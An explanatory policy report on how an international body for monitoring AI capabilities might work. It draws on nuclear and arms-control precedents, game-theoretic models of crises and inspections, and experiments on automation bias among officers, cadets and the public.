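# International bodies for monitoring AI capabilities, and what nuclear and other monitoring regimes suggest about them

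## What a monitoring body does, and what states would want to know

An international AI monitoring body would measure what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, and report the results to its member states. Several states and scholars have proposed some form of one. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China start by tracking chips and research and sharing what they learn, partly so that neither mistakes a rapid advance in AI for a sign of imminent aggression. People mostly discuss such a body as a way of policing a treaty. It might also help in a crisis, when one state has to work out why another acted as it did and both use AI in making decisions.

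Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea, and analysts in one see the other's air defences, missile crews and patrol aircraft go on alert within about four minutes. The analysts suspect that software played a part, since staff working by telephone would probably need longer, but they cannot tell what part. The rival's leaders may have ordered the alert as a warning, or a duty officer may have accepted a machine's recommendation and the leaders may only now be learning of it.

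A deliberate warning calls for an answer to the leaders who sent it, but an alert that an officer approved on a machine's advice may carry no message at all. Erskine and Miller argue in *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) that states judge a rival's readiness to fight by assuming that human deliberation, fear and restraint lie behind its acts, and that AI can make this assumption false without outsiders noticing. If the analysts can't tell which it was, they will probably assume the worst. Militaries tend to do this with each other's intentions and capabilities, according to *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

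The case is hypothetical, but some of its parts exist. The US military runs the Maven Smart System, software that pools data from many sources and supports decisions with AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 all American combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field, had licences for it. Among other things, such software can flag unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest to a commander ways to deter it. That is close to how the rival's own staff would see the alert case. There is less evidence about the highest level of decision-making, and Erskine and Miller themselves call it speculative that AI will increasingly shape decisions to go to war.

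### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting and reporting information about an activity, whether or not any rule governs it. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other information, whether a party keeps a commitment. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a broken commitment, which states usually do themselves. Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on international organisations in arms control, that people don't distinguish monitoring from verification in everyday speech.

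*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a study for the US Congress, divides the process into parts. Treaty language sets out what the parties may do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then evaluate whether the findings are consistent with the treaty and, if they are not, decide how to respond. Collection and analysis are technical, but Woolf calls evaluation essentially political, because the treaty's words may be vague and some uncertainty in the data always remains. The same division applies to inspectors. Ifft writes that under the American treaties with Moscow, an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

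Four existing organisations recur in proposals for AI.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can pick up a nuclear explosion.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives states' declarations about their chemical weapons and carries out inspections.
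- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and inspects nobody.

Nuclear regimes show that monitoring, verifying compliance with a treaty and punishing violations can be done separately. The CTBTO already gathers and shares data, although the treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force. The IAEA's board went further in 2003, when it reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, but neither had acted when Ifft wrote. An AI body could therefore begin as a monitor only, with no treaty to verify and no power to punish.

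A body meant to help in a crisis would want different information than a treaty inspectorate does. Woolf distinguishes the verification value of data from its intelligence value. Verifying a cap on launchers requires a count of launchers, but not knowledge of the routine by which a crew goes on alert, which may matter more in a crisis. Providing that kind of understanding would be the crisis body's whole purpose, though treaty monitoring also yields some of it as a by-product. Senator Jon Kyl warned in 2009 that when the START nuclear treaty expired, the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russia's strategic forces.

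The precedents are weakest on this point. Ifft considers judging intentions a level harder than gathering and interpreting data. The test-ban treaty avoids the problem by prohibiting explosions but not preparations for them; a state cannot even request an inspection on the ground that another seems to be preparing a test. The analysts in the alert case want to know how a decision came about, which is much closer to judging intentions than to counting objects.

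### Capability and dynamics

AI capability means what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it properly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Setup matters more than it used to. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, explains that recent models can use more or less computing power to reason before they answer, and that they can do many tasks at high effort that they can't do at low effort. A score therefore means little unless the monitoring body also publishes the test conditions.

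Ifft complains that officials use the word "capability" loosely, so that listeners infer a violation. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has "the capability to manufacture biological weapons", for example, but the phrase sounds alarming. A finding that a state could automate its alerts would mislead in the same way, because many states could do so.

"AI dynamics" means changes over time in capabilities, computing resources, adoption and behaviour. Maven's history shows why a state would want to know about these changes as well as current capabilities. When the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the software in August 2020, the trial did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and by 2025 it had 20,000 active users across the American forces. A foreign government that had only an accurate test result from 2020 would have badly misjudged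 what American staffs could do in 2026.

Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that a body could track of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. "National Inference Compute" would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time from a government's decision to redirect computing to a national purpose until that capacity is running. Latency matters in a crisis because a state that believes it has time to answer a rival's gain in AI has less reason to strike first.

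### Where a machine enters a decision

In a human-machine team, people and AI systems share the work of reaching a decision, and a person is nominally responsible. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* advises commanders to consider the team as a single system in a given context. A good model and a good officer can still work badly together, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide this bias into errors of omission, when people fail to act because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output despite evidence that it would serve them better.

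Erskine and Miller distinguish these teams from automated self-defence, where a machine responds to an attack without human involvement for a time. In a team, the software only advises. Officials have given advisory software less attention than autonomous systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software can enter a security decision at four points.

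AI software can scan sensor feeds and raise a warning when it detects an unusual pattern. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that data about war are scarce. Both problems are likely to arise in a confrontation between major powers. A watch officer with hours to respond can wait for data from another sensor or call an embassy, but an officer with only minutes has little to go on besides the warning. When the software raises no warning, it is no easier for the officer to check whether it has missed something.

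Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can condense hundreds of reports into a one-page intelligence summary, but CSET cautions that they may state wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it. Readers without time to open the underlying reports treat the summary as the evidence. This problem is worse because the summary usually arrives before the reader has formed a view. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure over-relied more on AI advice when they saw it before answering. Erskine and Miller add that a president could face several conflicting AI-generated assessments, because each of the 18 US intelligence organisations may come to run its own systems.

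AI can draw up the options, and the change in speed is easiest to see in this task. The US Air Force has tested this in a series of trials called DASH. In one, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans of attack, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, some of which would not have worked. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next trial the tools took under a minute and people took around 19 minutes. It found that 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. This was a simulation, and the viability figures compare the best tools with typical human performance, but the advantage is large. When time is short, the main difficulty becomes checking plans rather than writing them. An officer who spends one minute on each of ten plans needs ten minutes,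 but the whole alert in the example took four. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also object that people can hardly verify these systems' recommendations independently under time pressure.

Finally, it can forecast how the rival will respond. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking, and holds that no software can remove all the uncertainty from questions such as what an enemy will do. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint study with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, likewise lists modelling individuals' decisions as one of its two main challenges. In a slow crisis, a government can test a forecast by making a small move and waiting for the rival's response, but in a fast one it has to rely on the forecast instead.

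Evidence is mixed on whether staff defer more to an AI when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images with AI advice. Under a time limit, the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight, but they did not abandon their own correct answers for wrong advice any more often. According to the paper, earlier findings also conflict.

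### From measurement to understanding

For a monitoring body to help the analysts in the alert case, four things have to hold.

1. Measurement: the body measures AI systems, and does it accurately.
2. Belief: states learn the result and believe it.
3. Behaviour: the result carries information about how a team using such systems behaves.
4. Reading: that information changes how a state reads a rival's act.

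If any link breaks, monitoring fails to serve its purpose, however strong the other links are. The links also differ in how much the body would need to know about military systems.

A monitoring body can learn something about military AI by testing civilian models alone. Erskine and Miller recount that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make models available to American defence agencies through partner companies, and that one partner, Scale AI, built a military model called Defence Llama on Meta's openly released Llama 3. When a military tool is built on a civilian model, tests of the civilian model can show roughly what the underlying model can do and what tendencies it has. They cannot show what further training, secret data or a different screen layout has changed. Military adoption is even harder to observe from outside. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had direct access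 to Maven but still describe their knowledge of current systems as limited, partly by classification. States also have a reason to hold back from cooperating, because, as Imbrie and Kania of CSET observe, cooperation on AI safety can lower the risk of miscalculation but also help a competitor field reliable military AI sooner.

Whether states believe a monitoring body's findings depends first on the body's reputation. Ifft judges that, after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most of the world trusted the conclusions of respected international bodies over those of any single country. But a state may still suspect that its rival submits one model for testing and gives its officers another. To remove that suspicion, the body would need some way to confirm that the tested model is the one in service, which again raises the question of access to command centres.

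How people behave when they use AI is the most demanding thing to assess. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A system with a higher capability score may therefore have a less watchful team. Experiments with civilian models and volunteers can establish general tendencies, but the results depend on who takes part. The 236 West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were less prone to such bias than the general public. To say anything about a particular rival's staff, a monitoring body would need to know how they train, how many minutes they have to decide and who may overrule the machine, and few militaries are likely to volunteer that information.

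Only the rival's own records could show whether a machine recommended a particular alert. An outside body could at most estimate how often staffs using such software go on alert needlessly, but that rate can still help analysts interpret an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the alert the analysts put the chance of a coming attack at 10 per cent. They think a rival preparing to attack would go on alert nine times in ten, and a rival with no such plan one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the alert raises the chance of attack to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. Now suppose the body's tests indicate that staffs with this kind of software go on alert needlessly three times in ten. The chance of attack is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent, and the analysts have better grounds to telephone the rival before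 they act. If the tests had instead put needless alerts at one in a hundred, the chance would be about 91 per cent, and the body's report would have made the alert look more dangerous.

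## Theory: when outside information calms a crisis and when it does not

Accurate information can make a crisis safer or more dangerous. Theories of why states go to war, and why they so rarely agree to limit their weapons, help explain when each happens.

### How private information leads to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should both gain by agreeing to roughly the division that a war would produce instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. One of his answers is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead the other about them.

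In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute a stretch of sea that each values at 100 points, and the first would win a war over it 60 per cent of the time. The first state would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won, so war is worth 50 points to it. If the second state would also lose 10 points, war is worth 30 to it, and both prefer any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70 points. But the second state may be reluctant to fight because it would lose 30 points, and only its own leaders know whether it is. A reluctant state would concede as much as 90 points.

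The first state can ask for 70, which either kind of rival would accept, or gamble on 90. If it thinks the rival is 60 per cent likely to be reluctant, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 points, so it asks for 90. The rival is resolute four times in ten, and then they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. A resolute rival can't prevent this by announcing its resolve, because a reluctant one would announce the same thing.

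States therefore look for actions that a bluffing rival would avoid, such as putting forces on alert. An alert tires crews, costs money and risks accidents, so leaders who order one reveal something about their resolve. That inference fails if a duty officer approved the alert on a machine's advice, because no leader chose to accept those burdens.

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. A state that expects to be much stronger in five years may promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Two states can go to war for this reason even if both are perfectly informed.

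### What a neutral source can add

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help governments cooperate largely by giving them better information about one another. In a crisis, an outside body has less reason to mislead than the rival does. Suppose the outside body's evidence persuades the first state in the example that the chance its rival is reluctant is only 40 per cent. The gamble is then worth 66 points, less than the safe 70, so the first state asks for 70 and gets it.

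The same kind of evidence can also cause a war. A state that sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival would concede 90 asks for only 70 and runs no risk. If a partly reliable report then raises its estimate to 60 per cent, it asks for 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. Complete knowledge would remove the danger whichever estimate the state started with, because it would ask for exactly what its rival would concede. A monitoring body will never have complete knowledge, so its reports will sometimes lead a cautious state to risk war.

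Sarah Kreps nonetheless makes a strong case for openness in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions drives miscalculation more than the capabilities do. She draws a parallel with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She suggests that governments could reduce the uncertainty about AI by following published test results and the computing power that developers use, without inspecting anyone's code. She concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off.

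Neutral observers have a mixed record. In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), Dan Lindley studied cases that included four UN peacekeeping missions and the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation among the great powers after Napoleon's defeat. He found it surprisingly hard for UN monitors in buffer zones to make the two sides more transparent to each other. Missions helping to build new governments, as in Namibia and Cambodia, did better when they used information to refute dangerous rumours. The question of whether a machine or a leader triggered an alert is like a rumour in that neither side can settle it by watching the other's troops. But the UN could often check a rumour on the spot, and an AI body will not be able to do the same because it will have no observers in the rival's command centre.

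### The fast alert, worked through

The earlier calculation used the rate of needless alerts. A monitoring body could also supply figures on how fast alerts come, which can change a decision. The four-minute alert shows how, again with invented numbers. Before the analysts consider its speed, they think it equally likely that the leaders ordered it deliberately and that staff accepted a machine's recommendation. Their government will put its own forces on alert if the chance of a deliberate act is above 30 per cent, so at 50 per cent it does. That threshold makes sense if ignoring a deliberate act would be a little over twice as bad as answering an unintended one.

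The analysts now consult a monitoring body's data. Teams with this kind of software go on alert this fast 90 per cent of the time when a machine leads the decision, but only 20 per cent of the time when leaders decide deliberately, because they confer first. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the alert was deliberate at (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent, so the government waits.

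The rival's leaders then learn to imitate machine speed by settling their orders in advance, so that 70 per cent of deliberate alerts are also this fast. By the same calculation, the probability that a fast alert is deliberate is now 0.35 / 0.80, or about 44 per cent, so the government responds after all.

| What the analysts know | Fast alert if deliberate | Fast alert if machine-led | Chance it was deliberate | Choice under the 30% rule |
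|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data on speed | unknown | unknown | 50% | Respond |
| The body's data | 20% | 90% | 18% | Wait |
| The body's data, after the rival learns to imitate | 70% | 90% | 44% | Respond |

The choice switches back if more than about 39 per cent of the rival's deliberate alerts are this fast, so the rival doesn't need to imitate a machine every time. The original data would also not change the decision if the analysts had initially put the chance of a deliberate act above about 66 per cent, as they well might after weeks of threats.

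The most dangerous period comes after the rival has learned to imitate machine speed and before anyone notices. Analysts still using the old figure of 20 per cent would compute 18 per cent and wait, although the true figure would be 44 per cent, high enough to call for a response under their own rule. Publishing the data makes this more likely, because the rival can learn from it which speed looks mechanical.

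However, leaders who order an alert as a warning want others to recognise it as one, and they can say so publicly or let the alert build up slowly. Mainly leaders who are preparing an attack would want theirs to look like a software error. Fast alerts without any message would then include both harmless errors and the most dangerous deliberate acts. Analysts could not tell these apart using a body's figures on speed, so they would need other evidence, such as whether the rival was also moving ammunition or cancelling leave.

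### Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure others

These calculations assume that a monitoring body can get the data. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse to provide it. The paper starts from a puzzle like Fearon's. Arming is expensive, so rivals should gain by agreeing to limit it, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by giving inspectors enough access, but refuses because of what else the inspectors would see.

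In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. More openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a round that fails. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The condition sets a minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The faster and more valuable secret arming would be,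 the higher this minimum.

The arming state's transparency also has a maximum, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Staying below this maximum is the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspections reveal nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, even if the arming state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon, and detection need not be perfect.

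Their clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who checked for weapons would have learned how to reach him while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at sites tied to his security, and senior American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons. A body that monitors AI would face the same difficulty, because outsiders can easily mistake a refusal to let inspectors in for evidence of guilt.

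Three historical settings cannot establish how often this trade-off prevents agreement, but the negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allow a before-and-after comparison. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile site. The Soviets refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two sides reached a deal.

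Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state was complying. In practice, a state may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that its rival will plant spies in the inspection teams, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

A body meant to help in a crisis can't limit its report to "complying" or "not complying", because analysts want to know how the rival's staff reach decisions, which an attacker would also want to know. It also has less to offer states in return for access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state opens up in exchange for concessions under an arms deal and stays closed without one. A body that only monitors therefore has a weaker claim than a treaty inspectorate to see anything military. Tests of civilian models largely avoid this problem because they don't require access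 to military sites.

### Technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the differences by two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical form, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how fast a state can convert civilian versions to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

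Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods as the technology changed, and compared these classifications with the history of attempts to limit the weapons.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on some limits, with restricted inspections or none |
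| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, from the 1970s, space technology: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of many uses and low distinguishability the "dead zone". Technologies can move into or out of it. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a missile freeze, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s most Soviet missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still used surface pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Satellites moved into the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

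Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of military use lie inside software and AI will be used throughout both armed forces and economies. In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an AI version of the IAEA "fundamentally flawed" when applied to the general-purpose models behind many products. They point out that inspectors of such a model might learn a good deal about a country's army and industry, whereas inspectors of a nuclear power station learn little about the army.

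This forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. Their 24 technologies are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and they deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI. They also study agreements to limit weapons, whereas a body that enforces no limit has no cheating to detect, so it matters less to it that military and civilian AI look alike. The similarity may even make tests of civilian models more useful, but monitoring could still expose other secrets.

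Inspectors of AI systems would also have less to measure than missile inspectors did. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the intermediate-range missile treaty could tell two missiles that looked identical apart by their neutron radiation. Experts from either side could check such a reading against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept.

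For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, though they admit that others can then respond only after the damage is done. A crisis body could apply this by collecting records of past alerts and near-misses, which outsiders can partly observe, without inspecting the software. The analysts could use such records because the rates in their calculation describe behaviour.

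### Gradual and abrupt gains

Better information helps least when the danger comes from a coming shift in power, and AI may cause such shifts. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI before it is too late.

If AI improves gradually as a country puts more resources into it, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the loss from waiting. If capability jumps abruptly, so that a small lead soon becomes decisive, the follower may lose more by waiting than by fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower loses 30 points by attacking and has an even chance of preventing the loss it fears from the leader's gains. If those gains are gradual and the feared loss is 10 points, attacking prevents a loss of only 5 on average, so it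 is foolish. If they are abrupt and the feared loss is 100, attacking prevents a loss of 50 on average, which is more than 30, and a calculating government might attack.

Pruet and colleagues also describe a mixed case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyber operations, and ordinary elsewhere. Performance in a single skill can improve abruptly. For example, some military plans have an opening move that looks attractive but turns out badly several steps later. A planning system that looks one step too few ahead will choose that move, while a slightly better one will avoid it. A small difference in computing power can therefore greatly change what a commander can safely attempt.

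A monitoring body would help most if gains were gradual and the follower wrongly feared a jump. Its reports could then show the follower that it still had time to respond. But if the body detected a real jump, a truthful report would give the follower a reason to attack that it might not otherwise have had. The leader could promise restraint but could not bind itself to keep that promise once it was stronger, which is Fearon's commitment problem. An early report would at least leave more time for negotiation. Reassuring reports may also fail to convince the follower, because steady past progress does not rule out a jump next year.

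Deterrence may still hold the follower back. Karl Mueller argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual rate of progress, and that leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war. He worries more about small covert attacks, which seem easy to carry out and deny but can escalate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on such attacks. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They argue that this expectation will deter states from trying. They recommend maintaining the arrangement by improving communication between rivals and placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one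 would not kill civilians.

The theory assumes that states can see one another's progress, but a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that they can't see it well enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built with far less computing infrastructure than American developers used, and senior American officials said they were surprised. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, or in any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress could provoke the rival, since the same spies can steal the technology.

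Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. An American government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) and sabotage the project. Or it might miss a new method and act too late. The commentary warns mainly that fear of both mistakes would reinforce itself, because each side has a reason to attack first if it expects the other to attack on weak evidence.

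Some of the disagreement concerns how secret AI development will be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe assume that companies will continue to lead the field and publicise their breakthroughs, while Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to follow progress precisely. Both may be right, since a government can know about a published model and still miss what a laboratory is using internally.

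The objection is persuasive about sudden breakthroughs but weaker about slower ones, because deterrence doesn't require certain detection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a moderate chance of exposure stops a state from cheating when secret arming is slow and brings a limited advantage. A bid for superintelligence might be fast and bring an enormous advantage, in which case the chance of detection would have to be very high to deter it. The DeepSeek example shows that officials misjudged a company that was about to release its model openly, but it doesn't show that a state could hide a large project for years.

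A monitoring body could correct some false alarms, for instance by confirming that a stock of chips is used for an ordinary cloud service. It would do this less reliably as the stakes rose, because a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to understate its progress. The body's list of important sites would also help anyone choosing targets.

### When a report exposes a weakness

Accurate monitoring can also cause trouble by tempting an enemy to attack or by weakening an alliance. Pruet and colleagues note that poor awareness of a rival invites pre-emption, but that better awareness can encourage an attack by making victory look achievable. Coe and Vaynman found that British officials between the world wars feared inspectors would reveal Britain's low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The officials also feared that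 France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, and Britain resisted the inspections.

AI creates similar weaknesses. If a body reports that a country's warning software often misses low-flying aircraft in bad weather, attackers learn when to strike. Pruet and colleagues add that a state has good reason to set traps for a rival it expects to plan only a few steps ahead, even if the state doesn't intend to escalate. Publishing how often a country raises needless alerts can also do harm. If everyone knows that its staff go on alert by mistake three times in ten, rivals will take its real warnings less seriously, and it may have to do something more dangerous to convince them.

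States with nuclear weapons have less to lose from publishing their software's faults than states without them. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give any state high confidence of destroying a well-organised nuclear force in a first strike. Weak software is therefore a poor reason to start a war with a rival that has such a force. Fearon thinks the more likely danger is that each side in an intense crisis comes to fear that the other is about to strike. Evidence that a fast alert may be a machine's error would be most valuable in such a crisis.

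The more specific a report is, the more it exposes. The analysts in the alert case need only a rough rate of mistaken alerts, not the sensor pattern that causes them or the headquarters most prone to them. A body could publish the rate for a class of systems and give details of a fault only to the state whose system has it. The general figure would be less accurate for any one rival, but states would have much less reason to keep the body from collecting it.

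## Experiments on decisions made with or by machines

To learn how often staffs using a given kind of software go on alert needlessly, a monitoring body would have to collect records of real alerts or run experiments. Researchers have tried three designs. In the first, they give people a machine's advice and record whether they take it. In the second, they let language models play out a crisis without people. In the third, they give the same crisis to models and human experts and compare their choices. Only in the first design do researchers observe people and machines working together, and few of those experiments involve a crisis.

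### People who take a machine's advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The participants in China and Russia all lived in cities. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds, they played ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden.

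In most rounds, a teammate then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the instructions described the teammate as thoroughly tested or still in training.

People who knew least about AI were the most likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. There is little evidence about the most knowledgeable people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the factual questions about AI. Participants also changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This matters to a monitoring body because publishing a good test result could itself make officers rely more on a system.

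In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 236 West Point cadets mentioned earlier and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent respectively, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

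By the paper's count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which suggests that algorithm aversion is the bigger problem, but that figure is probably too high because it seems to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 702 people in the public sample each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 that the paper analyses.

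It's less clear why the cadets did better. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in training, as well-trained users should, while the description made almost no difference to the young public sample. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

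These rates may be too low for the alert case. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas a watch officer usually sees the machine's warning first. The earlier research on time pressure found more over-reliance when the advice came first. The experiment also could not test whether people notice an attack that the machine has missed.

### Trials with officers and officials

The US Air Force's DASH trials resemble a working staff more closely. In the summer of 2025, seven development teams built tools to help air battle managers choose the best weapon for a target, and the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced 30 times as many options as the human-only crews, with about the same accuracy. Henley quotes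 an American lieutenant from the September trial described earlier, which also included Canadian and British operators. The lieutenant arrived sceptical but came to trust the tools as a starting point, and judged some of their output to be "about 80% solutions".

These are the organisers' own accounts, and neither includes the rate at which crews accepted bad recommendations. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before a simple correction. A crew that accepted everything from such a tool would carry out 30 bad recommendations in every 100, while a crew that caught 20 of those would carry out 10 among the 80 it accepted. Without the acceptance rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the operators' growing trust was justified or was the start of automation bias.

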